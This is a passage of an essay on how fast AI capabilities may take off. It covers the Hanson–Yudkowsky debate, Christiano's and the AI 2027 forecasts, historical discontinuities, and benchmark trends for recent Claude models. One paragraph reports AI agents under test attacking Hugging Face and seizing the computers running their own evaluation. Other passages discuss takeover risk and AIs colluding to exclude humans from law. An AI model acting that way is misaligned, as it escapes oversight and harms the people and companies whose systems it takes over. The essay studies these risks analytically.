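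Davidson (2026) returned to this feedback loop in *Updates from METR report*, published by the research organisation Forethought in November. It describes the loop as a chain in which a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index leads to more AI research labour, which leads to more total research effort, which leads to a higher score. Any of these links could be weak. The index might rise because models have become better at mathematics but no more useful in the laboratory. More AI labour might add little if people still have to check its work. More effort might produce only small gains if the remaining ideas are hard to find.

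### The AI 2027 scenario

Models like Davidson's produce dates and growth rates, but they don't describe what people would see happening. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their colleagues published in April 2025, sets out a scenario month by month. When it came out, Alexander told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that in their scenario AGI arrives in 2027 and potentially superintelligence in 2028.

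He explained that the heads of AI companies were predicting AGI within about three years and superintelligence within five. People thought this was crazy because the chatbots they knew could do little more than search the web. The scenario was meant to provide the "transitional fossils" between those chatbots and superintelligence. It illustrates Christiano's argument, since each system in the story is a somewhat better version of one that already exists. But Kokotajlo expected the process to finish much sooner than Christiano did.

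So far *AI 2027* has held up better than Alexander's median outcome for a forecast of this kind, which was "being totally humiliated". Before November, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, had a median forecast of about 2030 for an AI that could do all of AI research better than people. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Lifland has now moved his median to 2027, and that the group estimates AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. This supports the early part of the scenario, but the later part depends on full automation of AI research and a strong feedback loop after that, and neither has happened yet.

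### Christiano's forecasts in November 2026

Christiano used to expect advanced AI to arrive much later. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of its arrival at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Two months later, in a series of public lectures in Toronto, he argued, speaking only for himself, that capabilities would probably improve much faster within the next year or two, as AI began to automate AI research the way it had already begun to automate mathematics.

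In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview recorded around the same time, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI development continued on its current course. He also thought the risk of AI taking over within that year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, which is part of his case for slowing down. He said the most obvious way his predictions had been wrong was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated" (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

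One reason for the change was mathematics, where he thought AI had brought more progress in October than in the whole previous decade. In his second lecture, he considered what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called machine learning a lot like mathematics, but "messier" and more dependent on computing power. However, he said, it gets far more attention and investment, because AI companies want to automate their own research. The comparison is suggestive, but it probably understates how much the supply of chips could slow AI research, because a mathematician can check a proof without training a new model.

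Christiano also mentioned a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours each. A year earlier AI systems had done fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably, and by November they did around 40 per cent. Another reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano had recently raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the evidence. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. He said that any such number expresses a subjective opinion. Still, the estimates moved a long way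 in two months, which suggests that a few more months of data could move them a long way again, in either direction.

Whether a doubled pace leads to superintelligence soon depends on whether the pace keeps increasing. Suppose AI has just begun to improve at twice its old rate. If it stays at that rate, each year brings two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again every six months, the first year brings about 4.3 years of progress and the second about 17. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The same evidence strongly persuaded Davidson that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his confidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

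In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded in late November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo gave such an explosion more than a 50 per cent chance. Yet they agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even 20 per cent was high enough to require a serious plan.

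Christiano's 2018 view has held up best in its claim that weaker systems come first. Each generation of AI has done more of the research behind the next, and no single discovery explains the recent speedup. Dangerous behaviour has also appeared in a weaker form. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He thinks the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take complete control.

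Christiano's prediction about the economy is much more doubtful. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, world output will not have time to double over four years beforehand. The economy might still pass his test afterwards, if factories and laws held growth back for several years and output then doubled within one year. But the test was meant to show that AI would transform the world before becoming overwhelmingly powerful, and here the order would be reversed. By his own numbers, there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives while economic growth still looks roughly normal, as Yudkowsky predicted in 2021. Christiano would still expect it to come through a series of improving systems that outsiders could watch, and Yudkowsky never ruled that out. Economic growth before superintelligence was one of the few things on which their predictions clearly differed.

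## Why the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate did not pin down its disagreements

Hanson and Yudkowsky had more trouble finding a difference of that kind. In late 2008, they and two guests wrote about fifty posts on AI takeoff for their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. In 2011, the two men debated for ninety minutes in front of an audience. The collected debate is more than 700 pages long, but it is still hard to say what observation would have shown either man to be wrong.

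Hanson and Yudkowsky had an unusual reason to keep debating. According to a theorem in probability theory, two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions can't keep disagreeing once both know that they disagree. Both men held themselves to this standard, and by that standard, if they still disagreed after the first few exchanges, at least one of them was making a mistake.

### How the debate went

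On 18 November 2008, in *Setting the Stage*, Hanson listed seven points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put it at less than 1 per cent and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". In the reply printed in the book, Yudkowsky credited the idea to I. J. Good and didn't comment on the figure.

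Hanson asked for the best available statement of the argument. When none came, he wrote one himself in *AI Go Foom* and asked whether it was close enough to be worth answering. Yudkowsky offered a different version, apologised for writing it in a hurry, and added that Hanson seemed to think, wrongly, that he knew what Yudkowsky would say next. The posts that followed covered the origin of life, the evolution of brains, nanotechnology and the economics of chip-making.

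On 7 December Hanson began to wrap up, because the discussion had taken more time than he had planned. Three days later, in *What Core Argument?*, he complained that there wasn't much of a core to return to. The next day, a month into the debate, Yudkowsky replied to an earlier post of Hanson's with *What I Think, If Not Why*, a bare list of his positions. He said they could discuss his reasons only "after we get straight what my positions are".

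The 2011 debate, held at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, had a narrower subject. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky, who argued for the motion, and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. Hanson, who told the audience "You should be undecided," claimed a "win" (his quotation marks), but the more striking result was that 20 fewer people had an opinion.

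### Several claims in one word

Hanson's sentence in *Setting the Stage* contains at least five conditions: the AI is hand-coded, is a single system, starts nearly powerless, becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and does so suddenly and without warning. Suppose each man assigned a probability to every condition, assuming that the earlier ones held. If Yudkowsky gave each condition 65 per cent and Hanson gave each 39 per cent, their probabilities for the whole sentence would be about 12 per cent and 0.9 per cent. They would then disagree moderately about every condition. But they could reach almost the same totals if they agreed on 80 per cent for four conditions and Yudkowsky gave the last one 30 per cent while Hanson gave it 2 per cent. A reader therefore can't tell from the two totals whether the men differ in general outlook or disagree sharply about one point.

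The word "hand-coded" introduced a separate disagreement. Hanson thought the first machine intelligence would more likely be an emulation, a scanned human brain running as software. His figure was therefore low partly because he doubted that hand-coded AI would come first, which has nothing to do with how fast such an AI would improve. Developers have since taken a route that fits neither description well, writing a learning program and letting a neural network acquire most of its abilities from data. In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled someone asking whether he used neural networks in his own work, and his answer was "I think emphatically not."

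Yudkowsky's claim about speed also changed during the debate. On 1 December he defined "fast" as weeks or hours. On 9 December he argued that an AI that took off at all would probably need either less than a week or more than a century, though he called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument. Two days later he wrote that a foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson immediately pointed out that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. His case for a two-year foom therefore depended on secrecy, and both of them could have looked for evidence on that subject. Yet in 2013 Hanson still described the claim as a takeover within a short time, such as a weekend.

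Even if Hanson had completely won the argument about locality, Yudkowsky would not have been reassured. In a comment on *Wrapping Up*, Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of one another than that they won't collectively race ahead of people. He expected such AIs to have little trouble agreeing to cut humans out of the legal system. Hanson answered that the AIs would need the same laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to weaken those protections. This disagreement about law and cooperation among AIs would remain even if both men had the same forecast of AI progress.

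Hanson and Yudkowsky had a moral dispute as well as a forecasting one. Yudkowsky hoped that careful researchers would build the first superintelligence and give it values derived from those of humanity as a whole. Hanson warned that most people who believed such a project could succeed would see it as an act of war, however kind the researchers' intentions. Yudkowsky thought this reaction was probably making the argument more emotional, and Hanson's description of the planned AI as "a God to rule us all" suggests he was right.

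### No common measure of capability

In *What Core Argument?* Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. By capability he meant something like economic product. The world has nearly ten billion people, so an AI able to take it over would have to be about ten billion times as productive as one person, and it would start out far less productive than one person. Growth by a factor of 10²⁰ in a week takes about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours.

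Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He imagined that ordinary work would bring the AI to a critical point after some number of years, that the AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop advanced nanotechnology, and that it would grow further after that. That improvement is only 7 to 20 doublings, but he was measuring something closer to problem-solving ability. An AI that found scientific insights a thousand times as efficiently as a person might produce nothing of economic value on its first day. The two estimates therefore don't contradict each other, and neither man proposed a way to convert one into the other.

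Yudkowsky also thought it would be easy to pass the human level, because people waste so much of their thinking. He estimated that removing false leads, stubborn attachment to bad ideas and trips to the bathroom could speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. They disagreed about how much effort it takes to correct a visible flaw, and neither had an estimate of that effort.

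At Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether intelligence was the kind of thing that one project could be ahead in. Hanson compared it to the "betterness" of New York, which lies in thousands of small things. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with one function that somebody can simply build. If Hanson's comparison is right, a project would have to lead in thousands of areas at once, whereas if Yudkowsky's is right, a lead in one technology would be enough. A varied set of tests could have helped by showing whether systems that improve at one task tend to improve at the others too, but the audience had only the two comparisons to choose between.

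### Tested abstractions and stories about causes

Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that many researchers had already used successfully on familiar problems. He thought that it is far too easy to invent a new theory that seems to explain the past, and that the distant future is the worst place to try one out. He considered the economics of growth the most relevant field for a sudden rise in the world's general capacity to do things, where specialists had spent decades comparing models with data.

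Yudkowsky preferred to ask what causes a trend and whether that cause is about to change. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates by noting that it has killed other people, or by knowing what it does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method helps with a creature nobody has observed before. Yudkowsky thought that human engineers' speed of thought was a main cause of the steady improvement in computer chips, so he saw no reason to expect the same rate of improvement once the engineers were programs running on those chips.

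He expressed this in a simple model. Suppose computing power grows exponentially with time while people do the research:

y = eᵗ.

If the researchers run on the computers they are improving, Yudkowsky suggested applying the same function to the level already reached, instead of to time, and using the result as the growth rate:

dy/dt = eʸ, and therefore y = −ln(C − t).

Here C is a constant set by the starting point, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C. Yudkowsky expected growth much faster than exponential until something stopped it, not infinite computing power. But if progress under human researchers follows y = log t, the same substitution gives dy/dt = log y, and y doesn't grow at all from a starting level of 1. This is why he expected self-improvement either to stall or to explode.

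Hanson objected that the model kept one feedback loop and left out everything else, including diminishing returns. Growing economies contain many loops in which one improvement speeds up another, and they still usually grow at a steady exponential rate. He also asked how strongly better computers had to affect chip research for the effect to count. Yudkowsky suggested imagining Intel with far more or far less computing power and asking whether its progress would change tremendously or only slightly. Hanson asked where "slightly" ended and "tremendously" began. The question was promising because chip designers could have given evidence on it, and Hanson noted that one chip expert seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky. But within days Hanson was trying to end the discussion.

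Each man had a good objection to the other's method. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do so. Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson applied his standard of using tested concepts evenly, since Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers described a world nobody had seen. That model combined the number of workers and their speed of thought into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky replied that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and Hanson agreed that modelling speed separately would be reasonable.

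Hanson's best objection was that Yudkowsky's method produced almost nothing anyone could check. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky recalled being surprised when Hanson suggested comparing Yudkowsky's theory with historical growth rates, because he had never thought it should produce numbers. He felt able to say that progress should speed up at some point, but not by how much.

Hanson and Yudkowsky considered asking an outside economist to judge whose model had better support. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't necessarily trust growth economists on this, because all their experience was with humans. When Hanson suggested his colleague Garrett Jones, Yudkowsky was interested but asked whether the two had already discussed the issue. In 2012 Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each person insists on a favourite historical comparison and refuses to look at the details. Hanson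 answered in 2013 that the earlier transitions gave him only a weak starting estimate, which evidence about AI could change. I think that describes his position fairly, though he had set a demanding standard for the evidence.

### Closer than they sounded

On 8 December, three weeks into the debate, Yudkowsky's *True Sources of Disagreement* described Hanson's future as much like the present, but with cheaper labour and faster economic growth. Hanson pointed out that he had predicted a doubling time of a week to a month, not the six months Yudkowsky gave, and that he had discussed communities of minds that ran faster than people. Yudkowsky explained that he had taken the six months from one of Hanson's older papers, and changed the text. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with fourfold for one that doubles every six months, so Yudkowsky had been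 criticising a far tamer forecast than the one Hanson had made.

Hanson made a similar mistake with his figure of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. He also conceded more than his low probability estimate suggests. At Jane Street he agreed that the danger might be real and that somebody should work on it. In 2013 he fully accepted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be something new in the history of growth, though he doubted that one new factor would be enough. Yudkowsky conceded at Jane Street that a developer whose digital workers ran 10 per cent faster would not capture the whole market, because real markets are too inefficient.

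Hanson and Yudkowsky did find the central question. Hanson wrote in *Wrapping Up* that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", and traced it to how much a mind's architecture matters compared with the knowledge it contains. He asked how many powerful insights into architecture remained and how quickly anyone could find them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough for a takeover. The same day, Yudkowsky asked himself how much of the AI problem was large insights and how much was unavoidable detail. In his closing remarks in 2011, he named the same issue, saying that Hanson's view required intelligence to come from many small pieces that different groups develop in different places.

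Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on what to ask, but not on how to count insights. One commenter in 2023 saw the language model GPT-4 as the result of a great many small improvements. Another saw it as GPT-3 with much more computing power and a good deal of engineering, and expected a simple program to match it soon.

Kaj Sotala's summary, which comes just before Yudkowsky's 2013 paper at the end of the collection, makes the dispute look tidier than it was. Sotala begins by defining optimisation power as the ability to bring about outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance, then builds Yudkowsky's case in numbered sections. In the original posts, the same ideas appear out of order, with corrections in the comments. Sotala also writes that Yudkowsky "puts the probability at more than 10%", although Hanson had only guessed at Yudkowsky's figure. The summary is a much better introduction than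 the posts, but readers who start with it may think the two men exchanged probabilities for an event they had both defined.

### Predictions that were hard to score

During the debate, Yudkowsky posted a list of Ray Kurzweil's old predictions, many of which had failed. Hanson commented that scoring forecasts properly requires a probability for each item and another person's forecasts of the same items for comparison. In their own debate, the two seldom gave probabilities for a shared set of predictions.

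Yudkowsky came closest to pinning down the disagreement in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, where he listed outcomes that his analysis did not allow. In one of them, programmers push an AI that doesn't modify itself much up to the human level, then to the level of a very clever human and then slightly beyond, and its intelligence keeps rising smoothly. Ruling this out is a real prediction, and Hanson's view easily allows it to happen. But nobody can test the prediction until AI reaches that level, and Yudkowsky gave no date. Before then, any number of years without a foom would be consistent with his view, because he expected most AIs never to take off.

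Hanson's forecast was also hard to refute. Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the historical series of growth modes didn't continue. Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half, so even a complete failure of the pattern would not have surprised him much.

In 2023 a reader went through the book looking for incidental predictions that later events had tested. The reader judged that Yudkowsky had done better on Lenat's Cyc project and slightly better on whether AI would arrive before brain emulation. Hanson had done better on whether AI systems could share what they learned, whether improvements to one system would help others, and how important computing power was. On this last point, Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as clever as a human's. Two more disputes were too unclear to score confidently. The reader put Hanson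 a little ahead overall, and commenters immediately contested the results.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that Cyc had failed, but not on what its failure meant for Hanson's wider view that knowledge matters more than architecture. On one reading, Hanson backed the wrong project but was right about the importance of knowledge, since language models need so much text. On another, his admiration for Cyc shows that he expected people to engineer many separate skills and stores of knowledge, and thought it impossible for a general learning method to acquire them all. His own words support both readings. In the same post, he insisted that AI "just won't happen without a whole lot of content" and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture.

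Readers disagreed even more sharply about whether AIs could easily share content. Yudkowsky had written that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson expected developers to settle on common standards, as they had with other technologies, which would make sharing easier. The 2023 reader called Hanson the clear winner, because most developers now use similar neural networks, can adapt a language model to handle images, and can sometimes combine two related networks by averaging their internal numbers. One commenter was astonished by this verdict and would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because two separately trained language models can hardly exchange knowledge except when one trains on the other's output. Another observed that companies mostly train each new system from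 scratch and discard the old one.

I think each side is right about a different kind of sharing. Methods have spread widely, but most of what a model has learned stays inside it unless somebody copies the model or trains another on its answers. The argument about foom depends less on which of these counts as "trading cognitive content" than on how long a rival needs to catch up by any means. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave a figure for that time.

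### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

When Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano in late 2021, they searched for events on which they would bet differently. This was hard because both expected the years before a takeoff to look fairly ordinary. They found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under conditions that included the contest's time limits. Christiano put it below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more.

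In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast had been closer. But if we treat the forecasts as exactly 8 per cent for Christiano and 16 per cent for Yudkowsky, the result was only twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should have raised their probability for Yudkowsky's to about two-thirds. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have raised their probability for Christiano's to just 52 per cent.

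The bet was also only loosely related to takeoff. It showed that AI had become good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, which is consistent with AI progress bringing more surprises. It didn't show that one project would far outpace the others, and two companies reached the mark within days of each other. Still, this small bet specified an event, a deadline, and a probability from each side, which the 2008 debate did not.

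### The dispute as separate questions

The original argument is easier to test when each part is posed as a separate question. The table lists the expectations Hanson and Yudkowsky expressed between 2008 and 2013, along with suggested tests.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does AI take to go from doing nearly all AI research to far surpassing people? | Growth speeds up over several years | Weeks or hours, though two years would still support his case | Time between two levels of capability fixed in advance |
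| Does one project outgrow all the others? | Very unlikely | Yes, if a foom occurs | The leader's advantage over the next project, in months and in capability |
| Where do a project's improvements come from? | Mostly from a wider community | Increasingly from its own AI | How much a project slows down without outside advances |
| Do a few insights matter most? | No, many small ones do | Yes | Remove advances one at a time and measure the computing power needed to replace each |
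| Would outsiders notice in time? | Probably | Perhaps not | Ask outside evaluators to predict the next model's abilities before they see it |
| If many AIs surpass people together, do people keep their rights and property? | Yes, because AIs need the same institutions | No, unless the AIs value people | Experiments on whether groups of AIs keep agreements with weaker parties |

Each man could be right about some of these questions and wrong about others. If Yudkowsky is right about speed and Hanson about locality, several projects could surpass people within months while remaining close to one another in capability. If Hanson is right about speed and Yudkowsky about locality, one project could take years to pull ahead, and governments could see this happening and might still stop it. Researchers can't fully answer the first and last questions until AI is much more capable, but they can already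 study the others by looking at past technologies, the gaps between today's developers, and what happens inside a laboratory as AI takes over more of its research.

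## Evidence on jumps in capability and on developers' leads

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sudden progress from a few favourite cases, such as farming, the human brain and Fermi's reactor. AI Impacts tried instead to count how often such progress has occurred.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected suggestions of sudden advances, such as the cotton gin and penicillin. The researchers then looked for historical data on something each advance might have affected, and ended up with 38 trends. They called a discontinuity substantial if it equalled more than ten years of earlier progress, and large if it equalled more than a hundred.

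The researchers found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Many came from data so sparse or noisy that the earlier trend was uncertain. They judged that only ten events had clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. One was the first nuclear weapon, which was about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight.

These clear, large jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend, yet they supplied 14 per cent of all the progress. The frequency is the better starting point for estimating the chance that AI will jump next year, while the share of progress is better for estimating the chance that AI will pass a particular level, such as the ability to do all AI research, in a jump. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a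 loose upper bound for similar technologies.

The size of a jump also depends on how one extrapolates the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve fitted to that pattern.

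Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that the jumps were most frequent in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, with 4.6 jumps per trend against 0.7 for all other measures. Builders can push one feature very far if they accept poor results on the rest. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. If AI follows this pattern, a single skill is more likely to jump than overall usefulness.

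Other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic non-stop, in 1919, went about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but their speed couldn't affect the Atlantic record until they had the range to make the crossing. The first intercontinental missile produced a similar jump in 1957, because an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

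Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, contained a substantial jump. Chess progress was so smooth that a program four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. The image-recognition trend is much weaker evidence because it had only two years of earlier data.

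Ten years of progress is a very high threshold for AI. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on Epoch's index would be 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. AI Impacts' count would exclude a two-year jump, even though one could easily happen faster than a legislature can respond. The history is therefore evidence against an overnight leap to superintelligence, but it provides little evidence about jumps equal to a year or two of progress.

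### A faster trend with a step in it

Google DeepMind argued in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that AI progress is approximately continuous, meaning that general capability doesn't jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. Its safety plan relies on this continuity, because developers can then learn from each system before they build a much stronger one.

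Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be very fast. If research effort used to double once a year and automated researchers double it five times in a month, capability could rise as much in that month as it previously would have in five years, with no change in how it depends on effort. DeepMind itself considers such an acceleration possible.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested progress over calendar time using four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that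 fits the past but forecasts badly.

On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 and brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend roughly two to three times as steep. Grace noticed the same combination of a jump and a steeper trend in older technologies.

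WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a change. On the other three measures, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The test therefore can't show whether AI progress sped up once and then held steady or is still accelerating. A single speed-up would fit the expectation of steady improvement, though at a higher rate than its proponents used to assume, while continuing acceleration would fit an intermediate transition.

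### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that looked like another step. It measures its own models with a version of Epoch's index called AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model), the Anthropic frontier had been rising by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. The jump was therefore worth

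5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years,

or about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

The model's score has wide error bars. Anthropic says that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely, and that a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the score. Its later 95 per cent interval for Mythos Preview runs from 2.7 points below the central estimate to 3.9 above it. Applying that interval to the jump gives a range of about three to nine months, even if the trend line is exactly right.

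A larger figure circulated at the time. *Over eight months of progress in two* takes the steepest of Anthropic's estimates, a 4.28-fold rise in pace after Claude Opus 4.6, and multiplies it by the two months between the releases. This gives eight and a half months of progress, but two were expected at the old pace, so the excess is about six and a half. The estimate of the new pace also depends heavily on dates. If the same gain had taken three months instead of two, the estimated pace would have been a third lower. With an earlier breakpoint, Anthropic found that the pace had risen only 1.86-fold. The essay concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

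The models that followed provide a better test. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, scored only 1.0 point above the old line. Claude Mythos 5, released about two months after Mythos Preview, scored 161.3, up from 158.9. That gain of 2.4 points is equivalent to about 14 a year, almost exactly the old rate. Anthropic concludes that the line moved up once and then continued at its earlier slope, whereas compounding gains would have put Mythos 5 further above it.

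That is the natural reading, but the data are also consistent with faster progress. If the slope had doubled, Mythos 5 should have gained nearly five points instead of 2.4, but its score is uncertain by about four points either way. METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and considered the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, though it could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. In July Anthropic again found no dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Three months later, METR estimated that the company had doubled its pace.

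Whether the jump counts as continuous in DeepMind's sense depends on its cause. Anthropic credits human research, which it won't describe publicly, while thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, credits the model's greater size. If thezvi is right, capability jumped because an input jumped, as DeepMind would expect. If a new method caused most of the jump, Mythos Preview is a small example of what Yudkowsky has in mind.

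### Why single benchmarks leap

Mythos Preview's advance looks more sudden on narrower measures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Most of them test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of trend on that index.

Scores on a single test can jump much more. Opus 4.6 produced working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, but almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws. A slight improvement that lets a model exploit those two flaws can therefore raise its score from near zero to a high level. In later runs of this test, Mythos 5 produced a full attack in 221 of 250 trials, compared with 22 for Claude Opus 4.8, which was released only weeks earlier.

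The best score by a leading AI model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve, rose even more sharply, from about 0.5 per cent to 62.7 per cent in under six months of 2026. Steady progress can produce such a leap on the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses to combine benchmarks, where equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Three equal gains, each multiplying the odds by about seven, take the score from 0.5 per cent to 3.4, then 19, then 63.

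A combined index counts those three steps as equal. It also includes benchmarks of varying difficulty, so while scores on one are rising steeply, scores on others are already near the top or still near the bottom. At 14 points a year, Epoch's index rises by only seven points in six months. But averaging can also hide a real jump. If one dangerous skill improved suddenly while fifty others improved normally, the index would barely move, and officials who watched only the index would miss the jump.

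Testers can easily miss the early steps unless they give credit for partial success. A rise from 0.5 to 3.4 per cent is as large a step on the curve as the one that takes the score past 60 per cent, but in a test of 100 trials it means perhaps three successes instead of one.

A discontinuous takeoff would become much more plausible if outside evaluators confirmed that one model was two years ahead of trend (28 points on Epoch's index) across many unrelated benchmarks, without a comparable rise in computing power. Mythos Preview is far below that threshold, but several jumps of its size in quick succession would point to an intermediate transition. The case for continuity gets stronger each time evaluators correctly predict a new frontier model's scores from those of earlier models, especially if the public hasn't seen the new model.

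### How far ahead the leaders are

The leading companies' public models have been close in capability. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* compares that model, released on 16 April 2026, with models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released in the previous ten weeks. All four scored between 156 and 160. At a rate of 14 points a year, the gap between the highest and lowest scores equals less than three and a half months of progress. Opus 4.7 ranked third when it came out but had fallen to thirtieth by the time the best score reached 173.

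New methods have also spread quickly. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, for anyone to download. OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek was only a few months, even though the advance was big enough to change the trend of the whole field.

Public rankings can't include what companies keep for themselves. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it considered general release unsafe. When it released Opus 4.7 to everyone, it conceded that the new model was weaker (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Allowing for the nine days between the two announcements, Opus 4.7 was about 4.5 AECI points behind, or four months of progress at the old rate. At the end of May, Anthropic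 (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.8 had not closed the gap either. Ordinary customers got a model in Mythos Preview's class in June, when Anthropic released a version of Mythos 5 as Claude Fable 5.

The gap between Anthropic's restricted and public models was thus slightly larger than the gap between the three companies' public ones, so nobody could have worked out the companies' true order from the models on sale. Anthropic was not necessarily four months ahead of its rivals, because they had unreleased models too.

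### Whether a small lead could be decisive

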